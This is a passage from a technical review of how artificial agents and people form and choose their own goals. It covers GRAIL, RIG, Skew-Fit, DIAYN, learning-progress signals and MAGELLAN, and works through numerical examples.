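The evidence for GRAIL comes from simple worlds. Schillaci et al. (2021), in *Intrinsic motivation and episodic memories*, count GRAIL among the very few studies of intrinsic motivation in robots to use more realistic visual input, but its world contained only a few rounded objects, and it encoded images and goals in black and white. The published results for C-GRAIL measure how well it learned skills more than how it discovered goals. Up to nine obstacles could stand near the spheres, in 512 possible arrangements. C-GRAIL learned to reach all three spheres every time after about 8,000 trials,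 while a version that treated every arrangement as a separate context succeeded only about 80% of the time near the end of 50,000 trials. The experiment shows why it helps to store an outcome separately from the movement that produced it. In one representative run, the robot learned four policies for touching the left sphere while the goal stayed the same.

GRAIL finds new goals as a by-product of doing other things. In *A Motivational Architecture for Open-Ended Learning Challenges in Robots*, Romero, Baldassarre and colleagues (2025) point out that this works while the robot is clumsy but becomes inefficient as its skills improve. A robot that moves straight to a button seldom bumps into anything else on the way. Their architecture, H-GRAIL, makes goal discovery a motivation that the robot can choose. A selector alternates between looking for new goals and getting better at known ones.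 When it chooses discovery, another component picks a starting situation from which the robot has often found new goals. The robot arranges the objects to match that situation and explores from there.

Romero and colleagues tested H-GRAIL on a real UR5e robot arm at a table with buttons, boxes and a red cylinder. The robot could discover six goals: pressing each of three buttons, grabbing the cylinder, and putting it in a square box or a round one. Each of the ten runs lasted 1,500 epochs, and halfway through, the experimenters removed one button and added the round box. They compared H-GRAIL with two simpler systems, one that found goals only by chance and one that could decide to explore but could not choose where to start. H-GRAIL discovered the goals that depend on other goals, such as putting the cylinder in a box, much earlier than either. H-GRAIL changes when and from where the robot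 looks for goals, but the robot still forms its goals from visual changes. When the robot grabs the cylinder, the arm hides it from the camera, and the robot stores the cylinder's disappearance as the goal. People would describe this goal as "cylinder grabbed", but knocking the cylinder off the table would probably match it about as well.

### Touch goals that change with skill

In GRAIL, the description of a goal is fixed once the robot has stored it. Mannella, Santucci and colleagues (2018), in *Know Your Body Through Intrinsic Goals*, built a model in which growing skill also shapes the description. They proposed that babies learn about their own bodies by forming goals from touch sensations instead of relying on random movement. Their main argument for goals is that a baby can touch its chin or its shoulder from the same starting position, so something internal must determine which movement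 it makes, because what it senses at that moment cannot. They did not test this against a model without goals.

The simulated body is flat, with a torso and two arms of three joints each. Thirty touch sensors cover it and respond when a hand comes near. The model forms goals in five steps.

1. The arms move, a hand touches the body and some sensors become more active. The program records the increase as a pattern.
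2. A self-organising map with 25 units sorts the pattern. Each unit stores a prototype, which is a typical pattern for one kind of touch. The unit with the closest prototype wins, and the program shifts its prototype, and those of its neighbours, towards the new pattern.
3. Each unit is also a possible goal. At the start of each trial the program picks one, favouring units for which the body has recently succeeded more often than predicted. The arms then follow a mixture of what they have learned for that goal and random motion.
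4. If a touch activates the chosen unit, the trial is a success. The program stores the posture that produced the touch, and a predictor raises its estimate of the chance of success for that goal.
5. This estimate then controls how far the prototype may still move.

The fifth step follows a simple rule. Let w_j be the prototype of unit j, x the new touch pattern, ψ_j the estimated chance of success for goal j, and ψ̄ the average of these estimates over all goals. For a winning unit, the change in the prototype is

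Δw_j = (1 − ψ̄) · (1 − ψ_j) · (x − w_j)

Suppose the average chance of success is 0.5. A goal that the body never achieves has ψ_j = 0, so its prototype moves halfway towards the new sensation. The prototype of a goal that it achieves 90% of the time moves only 5% of the way (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05), and that of a goal it always achieves doesn't move at all. A goal therefore changes less as the body gets better at achieving it.

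Mannella and colleagues ran 20 simulations of 8,000 trials each. In the typical run they describe, the goals came to cover the whole body with only partial overlap, and the arms learned to achieve each of them. Touches that random movement often produces, such as those on the chest, where both hands can easily reach, came before rarer ones. Some goals formed and then gave way to others before the set stabilised. When the experimenters packed two thirds of the sensors into one third of the body, the touches shifted towards that part, so sensor placement also influences what the goals are about.

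They call the link between goals and competence critical to forming stable goals that cover the body. In one test, they removed the smoothing from the signal that selects goals but left the rule for the prototypes unchanged. The signal then changed quickly, the body no longer concentrated on one goal at a time, and the model failed to converge. This is good evidence that practice needs some persistence, but weaker evidence that competence has to shape the descriptions themselves.

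The touch model also handles contingency, the dependence of an outcome on the agent's own action, differently from GRAIL. Any touch can shift a prototype, but only a match between the chosen goal and the resulting touch can raise ψ_j and so help to settle the goal. A sensation that the body cannot reproduce on purpose therefore never becomes a settled goal. The drawback is that a goal's content can't be separated from the learning of the skill, because the same estimate of success controls both.

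### Observations that become a goal space

A list of stored events works when there are few outcomes worth reproducing. But the ball can lie anywhere on the table, so the list would need a separate entry for each position. A generative model avoids this problem by learning to produce observations similar to past ones. The agent can then draw any number of goals from the model.

*Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (2018) introduced RIG, the best-known method of this kind. RIG uses a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses a camera image into a short list of numbers, the code z, and the decoder tries to reconstruct the image from that code. Training favours accurate reconstruction, but it also keeps the codes close to a simple distribution, usually a bell curve centred on zero. As a result, the decoder can turn a code drawn at random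 from that distribution into a plausible image.

1. An exploration policy collects images of the table.
2. The autoencoder trains on these images, and the program fits a distribution to the resulting codes.
3. The program draws a code z_g from this distribution, and the code becomes the goal.
4. A goal-conditioned policy takes in the code of the current image, z, together with z_g, and tries to bring the two together. Its reward is the negative distance between them, r = −‖z − z_g‖.
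5. During training, the program also replaces old goals with new draws from the model and recomputes the rewards, a form of hindsight relabelling.

If the current image has the code (0.2, 1.1) and the goal has the code (0.2, −0.4), the reward is −1.5, and it rises to 0 as the codes converge. The autoencoder determines both what the goal is about and how to measure the distance to it, so the designer never writes down either.

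The content of the goals therefore depends on what the autoencoder keeps when it compresses an image. Suppose the lamp's bulb covers 20 pixels out of 10,000. The autoencoder can leave out the bulb and still reconstruct the image almost perfectly. If it does, "lamp on" and "lamp off" have the same code, and no goal can specify one rather than the other. Compression probably also gives some protection against the noise screen, because a random pattern can't be compressed into a short code and the encoder is likely to drop most of it.

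Motivation plays little part in how RIG forms goals. RIG draws goals roughly as often as similar images occurred in the past, without favoring those that are new, difficult or instructive. The agent does reward itself for approaching its goal, and curiosity can help collect the first images, since the RIG paper mentions exploration bonuses as one way to do this. But the autoencoder's training does not depend on what the agent is curious about or good at.

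RIG (2018) also assumes that the agent can reach any state in its data at any time, which *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (2019) identifies as a key limitation. If the arm practised with a red ball yesterday and has a blue one today, RIG may set it the goal of a red ball in the corner. The 2019 paper's method, CC-RIG, samples goals based on the scene in front of the robot. *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination* (2025) considers this only a partial solution, because the model still doesn't reason explicitly about physics, and proposes generating goals with a physics-informed autoencoder. Systems that store events face a similar problem. *Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience* (2019) explains that M-GRAIL, a successor of GRAIL, predicts how likely each skill is to succeed from a given starting condition, so it can identify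 when an attempt is worthwhile.

The other weakness of RIG is that it mostly repeats the past. If the ball usually ends up at the right edge of the table, most goals will show it there, the arm will mostly practise putting it there, and the new images will again show it there. Skew-Fit, which Vitchyr Pong's group published in 2020, breaks this cycle by favouring rare observations. Before retraining the generative model, it gives each stored image s the weight

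w(s) = p(s)^α, with α between −1 and 0

where p(s) is the probability that the current model assigns to the image. Because the exponent is negative, a less probable image gets a larger weight. The program trains the next model on a sample that respects these weights, draws goals from that model, collects new images while pursuing them and repeats the process.

To compare the two methods in numbers, suppose the arm has stored 1,000 images, with the ball at the right edge in 900, in the middle in 90 and in the left corner in 10. For simplicity, suppose also that all the images in a group are identical and that the model has learned their frequencies exactly. An image from the left corner then has a probability of 0.01. With α = −0.5, its weight is 10, compared with about 1.05 for an image from the right edge. The goals would be distributed like this:

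| Position of the ball | Stored images | RIG (no weighting) | Skew-Fit, α = −0.5 | Skew-Fit, α = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right edge | 900 | 90% | 70% | 33% |
| Middle | 90 | 9% | 22% | 33% |
| Left corner | 10 | 1% | 7% | 33% |

In 100 attempts, the arm would try for the left corner about once with RIG and 33 times with Skew-Fit at α = −1. The milder setting moves the goals gradually, over repeated rounds, towards an even spread over everything the arm has observed. If the arm achieved all its goals and the program then applied the weights to the new images alone, the shares in the next round would be 53%, 30% and 17%.

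With α = −0.5, Skew-Fit weights an image seen N times in proportion to 1/√N, the same formula as a common count-based curiosity reward. But in Skew-Fit, an image's rarity affects only how likely the arm is to draw it as a goal, not the reward for reaching it.

Skew-Fit can also favor random noise, as novelty rewards do. Suppose the arm can turn on the noise screen. In 990 stored images the screen is off and the scene is identical, and in 10 others the screen shows a different random pattern each time. If the model again learned the frequencies exactly, α = −1 would make all 11 distinct images equally likely to be chosen as goals. Random patterns that the arm can't reproduce would then make up 10 out of every 11 goals, compared with 1% under RIG. An autoencoder that leaves the patterns out of its code would reduce the problem.

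These methods mostly separate forming the content of goals from being motivated to pursue them. RIG shows that representation learning can produce a goal space without any preference among goals, and Skew-Fit adds a preference by changing only how the images are weighted. The separation isn't complete, because the weighted images also train the next model. An autoencoder trained on more images of the left corner will probably learn to represent it in more detail, so a preference for rare outcomes gradually affects what the agent can represent.

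### Skills that become distinguishable

In the two mechanisms so far, the agent starts with an outcome and looks for a way to reach it. In another family of methods, it starts with a set of numbered skills that have no content at first, and learns to make each one lead to states that the others don't.

Mutual information measures how well it succeeds. Let Z be the label of the skill that the agent is using and S the state it reaches. Then

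I(Z;S) = H(Z) − H(Z|S)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees the state, and H(Z|S) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are in bits if the logarithms are to base 2. The difference is the amount that the state reveals about the skill.

Suppose the arm has two skills and picks one by tossing a coin, so H(Z) is 1 bit. The ball always ends up on the left or the right half of the table. At first, both skills push it at random, so its final position gives no clue to which skill the arm used. H(Z|S) is still 1 bit, and I(Z;S) is 0. Later, skill 1 sends the ball to the left 90% of the time, and skill 2 sends it to the right 90% of the time. An observer who sees the ball on the left can now be 90% sure that the arm used skill 1. The remaining uncertainty is 0.9·log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1·log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits, so I(Z;S) is about 0.53 bits. If skill 1 always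 sends the ball to the left and skill 2 always sends it to the right, no uncertainty remains and I(Z;S) reaches its maximum of 1 bit.

DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need") turns this quantity into a reward. Benjamin Eysenbach and three co-authors published it in 2019. It adds a discriminator, a neural network that guesses from the state which skill is in use.

1. The program draws a label z at random, with equal chances for all skills, and keeps it for the whole attempt. This holds H(Z) at its maximum, so learning can raise I(Z;S) only by reducing H(Z|S).
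2. The policy takes in the state and the label, and acts.
3. At each step the discriminator outputs q(z|s), the probability it gives to the correct label.
4. The agent receives the reward log q(z|s) − log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of drawing that label in the first place.
5. The discriminator trains to guess better, and the policy trains to make the guessing easier. The policy also gets a bonus for varying its actions, so that the skills have to differ in the states they reach and not merely in their movements.

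In the two-skill example, p(z) is 0.5. When skill 1 sends the ball to the left and the discriminator is 90% sure of the skill, the reward is log₂(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.85 bits. When skill 1 mistakenly sends the ball to the right, the reward is log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ −2.32 bits. The average over successes and failures is 0.53 bits, which equals the mutual information. If the discriminator is less accurate than it could be, the average is lower, so the average reward is never an overestimate of how distinguishable the skills are.

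The reward also explains where the content comes from. At first, neither skill has anything to do with the left side of the table. Suppose that by chance skill 1 sends the ball there 55% of the time and skill 2 only 45%. The discriminator learns this difference, and skill 1 now receives a reward of 0.14 bits when the ball goes left and −0.15 bits when it goes right. The policy adjusts, the difference grows, and the discriminator's probability estimates move further from 50%. "Ball on the left" becomes the goal of skill 1 because learning amplified a chance difference. With another random start, it could have become the goal of skill 2. In simulated bodies with legs, DIAYN produced skills such as walking and jumping in this way, without any reward for either.

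Colas and colleagues write that a goal gets its meaning from both the goal-achievement function, which defines what counts as achieving it, and the policy, which determines how the agent gets there. In DIAYN these two arise together. The skill label is z_g, the discriminator's reward is R_g, and neither means anything before training. One objective both creates the goals and rewards the agent for reaching them, so the goals never exist without the motivation. This also makes the goals less stable than GRAIL's stored events, because the meaning of skill 1 can drift as long as the discriminator keeps learning, while "sphere touched" keeps its meaning.

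Empowerment is an older measure that also uses mutual information. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed it in 2005. It replaces the skill label with A, the agent's next action or sequence of actions. The agent's empowerment in a given state is the largest value of I(A;S′) over all ways of choosing those actions, where S′ is the state that results. Suppose the arm can push the ball in four directions. In the middle of the table, each push leads to a different place, so the empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner with walls on two sides, two of the pushes leave the ball where it is, so there are only three outcomes and the empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. An arm that sought empowerment would keep the ball away from corners.

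A noise screen that the arm can't influence adds nothing to its empowerment, because the patterns don't depend on its actions. A button that switches the screen to a random channel adds at most 1 bit, for the difference between pressing and not pressing, no matter how many channels there are. Seeking empowerment therefore doesn't trap an agent in front of noise the way seeking prediction errors does. But empowerment alone doesn't produce a goal, because it measures how many outcomes the agent could bring about without picking one and committing the agent to it. The arm that keeps its ball in the middle could reach many possible goals but isn't pursuing any of them. DIAYN can form goals because it fixes a label for the length of an attempt and rewards the agent for making that label recognisable.

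Mutual information depends only on whether outcomes can be told apart, not on how far apart they are. If the discriminator is precise enough, two skills that put the ball one centimetre apart score 1 bit, the same as two that put it at opposite ends of the table. After reaching that score, the agent has no reason to look further. METRA, which Seohong Park's group published in 2024, replaced mutual information with a measure that also takes into account how many steps separate the states that different skills reach. Chongyi Zheng and colleagues argued in 2025 that mutual information can still explain most of METRA's advantage, and they offered a simpler method based on it. Both approaches draw the content of skills from the states the agent visits, and the dispute is over how best to spread those skills across the states it can reach.

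### Goals outside the agent's experience

All of these systems form goals from past experience. The playroom agent could not have the goal of making the monkey cry out until the monkey had done so. GRAIL can store only changes that its camera has recorded. DIAYN's skills consist of states that its policy has visited. RIG can go a little beyond its experience, since a code drawn at random may decode to a new image, such as one with the ball between two familiar positions. But the autoencoder has no basis for generating something unlike its training images, such as two stacked balls.

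The format of the goals imposes a second limit, which more experience does not remove. However often the playroom agent kicks the ball across the room, it never forms a goal about doing so if the kick makes no sound. The touch model can't form a goal about what its hands look like, because it has only touch sensors. If RIG's code leaves out the lamp, more images in which the lamp is equally small are unlikely to make the code include it. In each case, the designer's choice of sensors, change detector or code size limits what the goals can be about.

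Practice can ease the first limit. The playroom agent came across the monkey's cry more often because it was already playing with the light, the music and the bell. H-GRAIL deliberately uses its skills to set up situations in which something new may happen, and in Skew-Fit, attempts at rare goals produce further rare observations. An agent that always drew the same easy goal would soon have nothing new to store. In these systems, motivation affects which experiences the agent has, and so helps determine the content of future goals even where it plays no part in representing the present ones.

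A goal such as "put the ball on top of the lamp" combines familiar things in a way the agent may never have observed. To form it, the agent needs a representation with separate parts that it can recombine, such as language. A stored image of a change has no such parts. RIG's code may use separate numbers for the ball and the lamp, but its training does not guarantee this, and the arm would still need an achievement function that recognises an arrangement it has never seen.

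## How an agent chooses which goal to practise

An agent that can represent many goals has to pick one before each attempt. The choice matters because practice is slow, especially on a real robot, and the agent improves much more by practising some goals than others. The robot arm may learn little from lighting the lamp if it already succeeds almost every time, or from trying to put the ball on a high shelf if it can never do so. The simplest rule is to choose a goal at random, with every goal equally likely. In some experiments, this rule worked about as well as more elaborate ones.

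*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) sorts the ways of choosing a goal into three families. The agent may prefer goals of intermediate difficulty, goals that are new or uncertain, or goals on which it is making learning progress.

### Difficulty, novelty and progress

Programs often treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who faces a row of slot machines and can only find out which one pays best by playing them. Each goal is a machine, and its payout is the selection signal w(g). A common rule gives most attempts to the goals with the strongest signals and spreads the rest evenly:

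P(g) = ε/n + (1 − ε) · w(g)/Σw

Here n is the number of goals, Σw is the sum of the signals over all goals, and ε is the share of even draws. The agent makes even draws because the signals change as it learns, and it can notice a change only for goals it still tries.

Suppose the arm has four goals and ε is 0.2, so that every goal has a probability of at least 0.05. Three of the goals are to light the lamp, to push the ball to a near mark and to put the ball on the high shelf. The fourth is to match the noise screen, which means that two chosen pixels must both be white when the attempt ends. That happens by chance in a quarter of attempts, whatever the arm does. The program records the success rate C(g) for each goal in two successive windows of attempts, and the signals then lead to these probabilities:

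| Goal | Success rate, earlier and later window | Difficulty rule | Novelty rule | Progress rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Ball to the near mark | 0.30, 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| Ball onto the high shelf | 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Matching the noise screen | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

The difficulty rule here is w(g) = C(g)·(1 − C(g)), using the later success rate for C(g). This is 0 for a goal the arm always or never achieves and largest at a success rate of 0.5. A cruder version accepts any goal with a success rate between two bounds, such as 0.1 and 0.9. Both versions steer the arm away from the shelf and mostly away from the lamp. But both treat a half-learned goal the same as one that succeeds half the time by luck, so the noise screen gets more than a third of the attempts.

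The novelty rule uses w(g) = 1/√(N(g) + 1), where N(g) is the number of times the arm has reached the goal. The table assumes counts of 399 for the lamp, 24 each for the near mark and the noise screen, and 0 for the shelf. The arm then spends most of its time on the shelf, the one goal it cannot reach. Skew-Fit also favours rare outcomes, but it largely avoids this problem because it bases its goals on images the agent has already collected.

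The progress rule uses absolute learning progress:

ALP(g) = |C_later(g) − C_earlier(g)|

Only the near mark has changed, by 0.20, so it gets all of the 80% that the rule distributes by signal, plus its share of the even draws. The lamp gets none of that 80% because there is nothing more to gain, and the shelf and the screen get none because practice has made no difference. The rule works without specifying which success rate is best for learning.

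Using the absolute value of the change lets the agent respond to forgetting. If its success with the lamp fell from 0.95 to 0.75, the change would be −0.20, and a rule that counted only improvement would ignore the lamp just when the agent needed to practise with it again. With the absolute value, the lamp gets as strong a signal as the near mark.

A variant multiplies progress by the room left for improvement:

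w(g) = (1 − C(g)) · ALP(g)

The variant changes nothing in the table, where only one goal shows any progress, but it matters when several do. A goal that rises from 0.30 to 0.50 and one that rises from 0.75 to 0.95 have the same absolute progress, but the variant gives them values of 0.10 and 0.01. Leaving aside the even draws, the arm would choose the first goal ten times as often as the second.

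### When chance looks like progress

The table uses exact success rates, but in practice the arm has to estimate them from a limited number of attempts, and the estimates fluctuate. With 20 attempts in each window, the arm might reach the noise goal four times in one window and seven times in the next, which looks like progress of 0.15.

The average size of this error follows from the standard deviation of the difference between two estimated success rates, which is √(2·C·(1 − C)/n), where n is now the number of attempts per window. For the noise goal this is √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75/20) ≈ 0.14. The average absolute difference is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, so the noise goal shows an apparent progress of roughly 0.11 on average, more than half of the real progress on the near mark.

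The lamp has false progress too, about 0.05 on average, while the shelf has none because every attempt fails. The estimate for the near mark averages about 0.21. If each goal's estimate took its average value, the probability of choosing the near mark would fall from 0.85 to about 0.5, and that of choosing the noise goal would rise from 0.05 to almost 0.3. The problem gets worse once the arm has mastered the near mark, because its real progress there ends and the noise goal then has the highest estimate of the four.

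Taking the absolute value contributes to the problem because it counts both chance rises and chance falls as progress. If the program kept their signs, they would cancel out over many windows. The variant with (1 − C) helps little. It cuts the lamp's false progress to a twentieth but leaves the noise goal with three quarters of its false progress.

Longer windows reduce the error, but only with the square root of the number of attempts, so the arm would need 2,000 attempts per window to bring it from 0.11 down to 0.011. By then the arm might have learned to reach the near mark and kept practising it long afterwards. A progress-based agent therefore has to trade speed against reliability, and in a large goal space it may not have enough attempts for either.

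### Which signal trains several skills fastest

*Which is the best intrinsic motivation signal for learning multiple skills?* (Santucci, Baldassarre and Mirolli, 2013) compared signals for selecting which of eight objects a simulated two-jointed arm should practise reaching. In preliminary tests, two easy objects took fewer than 2,000 attempts to learn and two hard ones took more than 20,000. The other four were out of reach. Each object had its own small neural network, which controlled the arm and learned whenever the program selected that object. An attempt ended when the hand touched the object or after 20 time steps. The researchers counted how many attempts the arm needed to average 95% success on the four reachable objects, up to a limit of 400,000.

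One signal, which was knowledge-based, used the error in predicting the arm's next state as the reward for choosing an object. The competence-based signals came from predictors that estimated only the probability P that the arm would reach the chosen object. The reward was 1 − P when the arm succeeded and 0 when it failed. These predictors differed in their inputs.

The best of them received only the label of the chosen object. It brought the arm to 95% after about 130,000 attempts on average, and after about 50,000 in its best run. Random choice never reached 95%, ending at 93%. The knowledge-based signal did slightly worse, with 91%. Its predictor made errors wherever the arm went, including on the way to objects it could never touch, so the program chose almost evenly among all eight objects.

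The predictors that could also observe the arm's position were less successful. Some were so slow to predict success that the arm kept practising easy objects it had already mastered. Others learned to predict success before the arm was skilled, so the reward disappeared too early. Without the arm's position, the label-only predictor could become accurate only as the arm became reliable, so the reward tracked the arm's skill.

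Santucci and colleagues also tested progress signals, computed as the drop in average error from one block of 40 time steps to the next. The label-only predictor was again the best, but it was slower than before and needed about 150,000 attempts even at its best setting. The researchers found these signals weaker and noisier than the plain errors, much as one would expect from the arithmetic for the noise goal.

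This result is weak evidence against learning progress because the setting favoured the rival signal. When the label-only predictor is accurate, P equals the success rate C. The arm then receives a reward of 1 − C in a share C of its attempts, for an average of C·(1 − C), which is the difficulty signal from the table. No object in this experiment could be reached by luck alone, so there was no noise goal for the arm to get stuck on. The goal of matching the noise screen would have given an average reward of 0.19 per attempt indefinitely. Santucci and colleagues warn that error signals can fail where success depends partly on chance.

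The finding that a selection signal should follow the agent's competence at the particular goal probably carries over to other settings, but how far even this holds outside simulation is uncertain. In *Intrinsic motivation learning for real robot applications*, Rayyes (2023) calls the transfer of these results to more complex robots an open question and notes that researchers have demonstrated only a few intrinsic motivation methods on real robots.

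### Goal exploration with and without progress

*Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (Forestier, Portelas and colleagues, 2017) describes a general framework for agents that explore by setting themselves goals. An intrinsically motivated goal exploration process, or IMGEP, resembles the autotelic loop, but it uses a fast, rough learner to pursue goals and collect experience, and a slower, more accurate one that trains on the results. Goals can concern a whole movement as well as its end state, for example "move as fast as possible while keeping to this pattern of steps".

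Their own version, Active Model Babbling, gives each object in the surroundings a separate goal space and works as follows.

1. The agent picks an object using a bandit rule with 20% random choices.
2. It draws a random target for that object, such as a position for the ball.
3. It looks in its memory for the movement whose result came closest to the target. It usually tries a variation of this movement, changing only the part after the object began to move, so that it doesn't lose its grip on a tool.
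4. In one attempt out of five, it leaves out the variation and measures its progress. It compares the new result with the result for the most similar earlier target. If the ball now lands 4 cm from the target and the earlier attempt missed by 6 cm, the progress is 2 cm.
5. A running average of these measurements becomes the selection signal for that object.

An agent that compares whole objects instead of single goals gets many more measurements for each signal, but it can't tell an easy target from a hard one for the same object.

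The researchers compared this agent with one that was the same except that it picked objects at random. They used three environments: a simulated arm with sticks for moving toys, a *Minecraft* scene in which a pickaxe gives access to a mine cart, and a real robot arm with joysticks that control a toy robot. All three contained objects that the agent could not influence. In the simulation these made up 10 of the 15 objects, among them a cat and a dog that wandered about at random. For most objects, the measure of exploration was the share of possible positions (or, for the blocks, combinations) that the agent had produced by the end. The medians were:

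| Object | Random choice | Progress-based choice | Sequence designed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic stick (simulation) | 36% | 61% | 67% |
| Pickaxe (*Minecraft*) | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| Breakable blocks (*Minecraft*) | 77% | 84% | 100% |
| Robot's own hand (real robot) | 24% | 23% | 22% |
| Left joystick (real robot) | 18% | 22% | 26% |
| Right joystick (real robot) | 11% | 18% | 17% |

Choosing goals by progress clearly helped the robot with the tools, but not with its own hand, which it can move without a tool. The advantage also shrank when the researchers tested skill instead of exploration. After training in *Minecraft*, the progress-based agents reached a median of 45% of the pickaxe targets, compared with 40% for those that chose goals at random. For the cart, the figures were 11% and 9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

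When Forestier and colleagues removed the uncontrollable objects from the simulation, random choice did about as well as progress-based choice. With those objects present, the random agent aimed two thirds of its attempts at things it could not control and explored less well, while the progress-based agent's exploration hardly changed. The progress signal therefore seems to have helped mainly by keeping the agent away from useless goals. Its ordering of the useful goals made little measurable difference here.

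Order does matter in these environments, though. Agents that always aimed at the magnetic toy never moved it, because they had to find the stick first. Random arm movements almost never touched the stick, but agents exploring positions of their hand moved it in about 1.5% of attempts. Agents exploring the stick then moved the toy in about 0.1% of attempts, which was enough to discover the toy. Agents that choose objects at random also go through these steps, because they keep returning to the hand and the stick.

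*CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2018) combined absolute learning progress with deep reinforcement learning. Its agent learns a single goal-conditioned policy for several kinds of goals in a robotic environment, whereas Active Model Babbling keeps a library of separate movements. Using a single policy increases the risk of forgetting, because training the network on one kind of goal can damage what it has learned about another. The agent focused on goals of increasing complexity and returned to those it was starting to forget. It also coped with distracting goals and changes to its body.

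Even so, an agent that follows progress may neglect goals that are hard but possible. Rayyes points out that a signal based only on improvement draws robots towards tasks that are easy to learn and away from the edge of their workspace. She favours combining two other signals, one that detects forgetting and one that grows with the robot's error on difficult goals. With this combination, learning took few enough attempts to be done directly on real robots. It might be risky for the arm with the noise screen, however, because an error-based signal would favour a goal the arm can never master.

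Agents that learn distinguishable skills, such as DIAYN, often choose which skill to practise uniformly at random. *Diversity Progress for Goal Selection in Discriminability-Motivated RL* (2024) proposes a progress-based rule for choosing goals in these agents, on the grounds that a learned distribution over goals could speed up training.

### Progress over thousands of goals

When an agent has enough goals, measuring its progress on each one becomes impractical. MAGELLAN addresses this problem for a language-model agent in a text-only world called Little-Zoo. Each goal consists of an instruction, such as "grow lion", and a starting scene with certain objects. The agent may have to pick things up, grow plants with water, feed plants to herbivores and feed herbivores to carnivores. If the scene contains no water, nothing can grow and the goal is impossible.

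Gaven and colleagues used 25,000 of these goals and trained each agent for 500,000 attempts. Drawing goals evenly would give each one only 20 attempts, which is one window in the example with the arm. A single round of tests, with 20 attempts per goal, would take as many attempts as the training itself. In addition, 80% of the goals were impossible, and only 25 goals (0.1%) involved growing a carnivore.

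One remedy is to group the goals and measure progress for each group, but an expert must decide which goals belong together. MAGELLAN instead learns to predict progress from the wording of the goal.

1. A copy of the agent's language model reads the goal and converts it into a list of numbers. A small network on top turns these into C(g), the estimated chance of success.
2. After each attempt, the program stores the goal and its outcome, and trains the estimator on recent outcomes. Goals with related meanings come to have similar lists of numbers, so growing one plant can also raise the estimate for another.
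3. The program keeps older versions of the estimator. The progress on a goal is the absolute difference between the current estimate and an older one, and the program can compute it without a new attempt.
4. The program draws goals in proportion to this progress. The share of even draws starts at 100% and falls to 20%.

Gaven and colleagues compared four ways of choosing goals, training agents eight times with each: MAGELLAN, even draws, progress measured separately for each goal, and progress measured over groups defined by an expert. Among the methods without expert groups, only MAGELLAN achieved at least 90% success in every category of possible goals. Even draws missed that mark this time, which is unsurprising because four out of five attempts go to impossible goals and only one in a thousand goes to a goal involving a carnivore.

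The agent with expert groups learned faster still. The experts had put all the impossible goals into one of five groups, so a random draw among the groups picked that group only 20% of the time, whereas MAGELLAN's random draws picked impossible goals 80% of the time. Some of the benefit of clever goal selection can evidently come from how a designer divides up the goal space, before the agent has measured any progress.

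MAGELLAN also estimated success rates for goals the agent had never practised. Its estimates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 for the expert groups and 0.53 for the method that tracked each goal separately and had to assume a success rate of 0 for new goals. MAGELLAN's error was largest for carnivores, at 0.30. In another test, the researchers replaced all the goals partway through training. If the agent was in the middle of learning about carnivores, MAGELLAN let it carry on with the new carnivore goals. But when the agent was making no progress on anything, it found something learnable sooner with the expert groups.

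Little-Zoo is deterministic, so an impossible goal fails every time and never gives a false sign of progress. The experiment tests whether MAGELLAN can handle a very large number of goals, but not whether it can avoid goals that are reached only by luck. Sharing information between similar goals should average out some of the chance fluctuations, though a family of similar goals that all depend on luck would still be a problem. The language model was also small, with 248 million parameters, and Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising their findings to open-ended learning in the real world.

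### How people choose their goals

If learning progress is a good guide for machines, it may also explain how people choose what to practise. Two earlier experiments found that it plays a part, alongside success rate in one and novelty in the other. But ordinary learning progress tracks changes in success rate, so it can miss progress that happens before the first success. Someone who tries the combinations of a lock one by one fails every time until they find the right one, so their success rate doesn't change even though they are getting closer.

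In *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024) call this hidden advance latent learning progress. They tested its influence on goal choice with an online game in which 175 people played alchemists. In each of 144 trials, a participant chose one of six potions to make, picked ingredients in order and saw whether the flask filled. Some potions took two steps and others four, and some recipes built on those for other potions. Participants received no outside reward for making a potion successfully.

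The researchers measured how much of the search was still to come:

L(g) = 1 − (different recipes tried)/(recipes possible)

With four ingredients and no repeats, a two-step potion has 4 × 3 = 12 possible recipes. After three different failures, L is 1 − 3/12 = 0.75, although the success rate is still zero. L drops to 0 as soon as the participant finds the recipe. Ordinary learning progress, by contrast, stays flat during the search and jumps at the first success.

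Molinaro and colleagues then fitted several models to the choices. In each model, a potion's value was a weighted sum of factors, and a higher value made the potion more likely to be chosen. All the models included past success with the potion. Some added ordinary progress, some latent progress, and some a preference for potions with related recipes. Latent progress explained people's choices better than ordinary progress did. People also differed in how they chose, partly depending on whether they had noticed that some recipes built on others.

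This is fairly good evidence that people use more than their record of successes and failures when they choose a goal. It is weaker evidence about the direction of their preference. L measures how much is left to explore, so a participant with a negative weight on it prefers potions that are nearly solved, while one with a positive weight prefers those with the most left to explore, and both would count as guided by latent progress. The game also suited the idea well, since each potion had a single recipe, the feedback was always right and a participant could rule out a recipe after one failure. Someone learning to juggle can't rule out a movement after one failed attempt. And since the experimenters supplied all six potions, the study concerns how people select goals and doesn't address how they come up with them.

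Latent progress could nevertheless provide information that the artificial signals lack. A progress-based arm can't distinguish a shelf it can't reach from one it hasn't reached yet, because its success rate is 0 in every window for both. An arm that tracked which ways of lifting the ball it had ruled out could detect progress towards the second shelf. It would need to know roughly how many ways there were, which is much harder for continuous movements than for 12 recipes. Molinaro and colleagues knew of no artificial agent that selected goals by latent progress.

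### Why progress in competence needs a goal first

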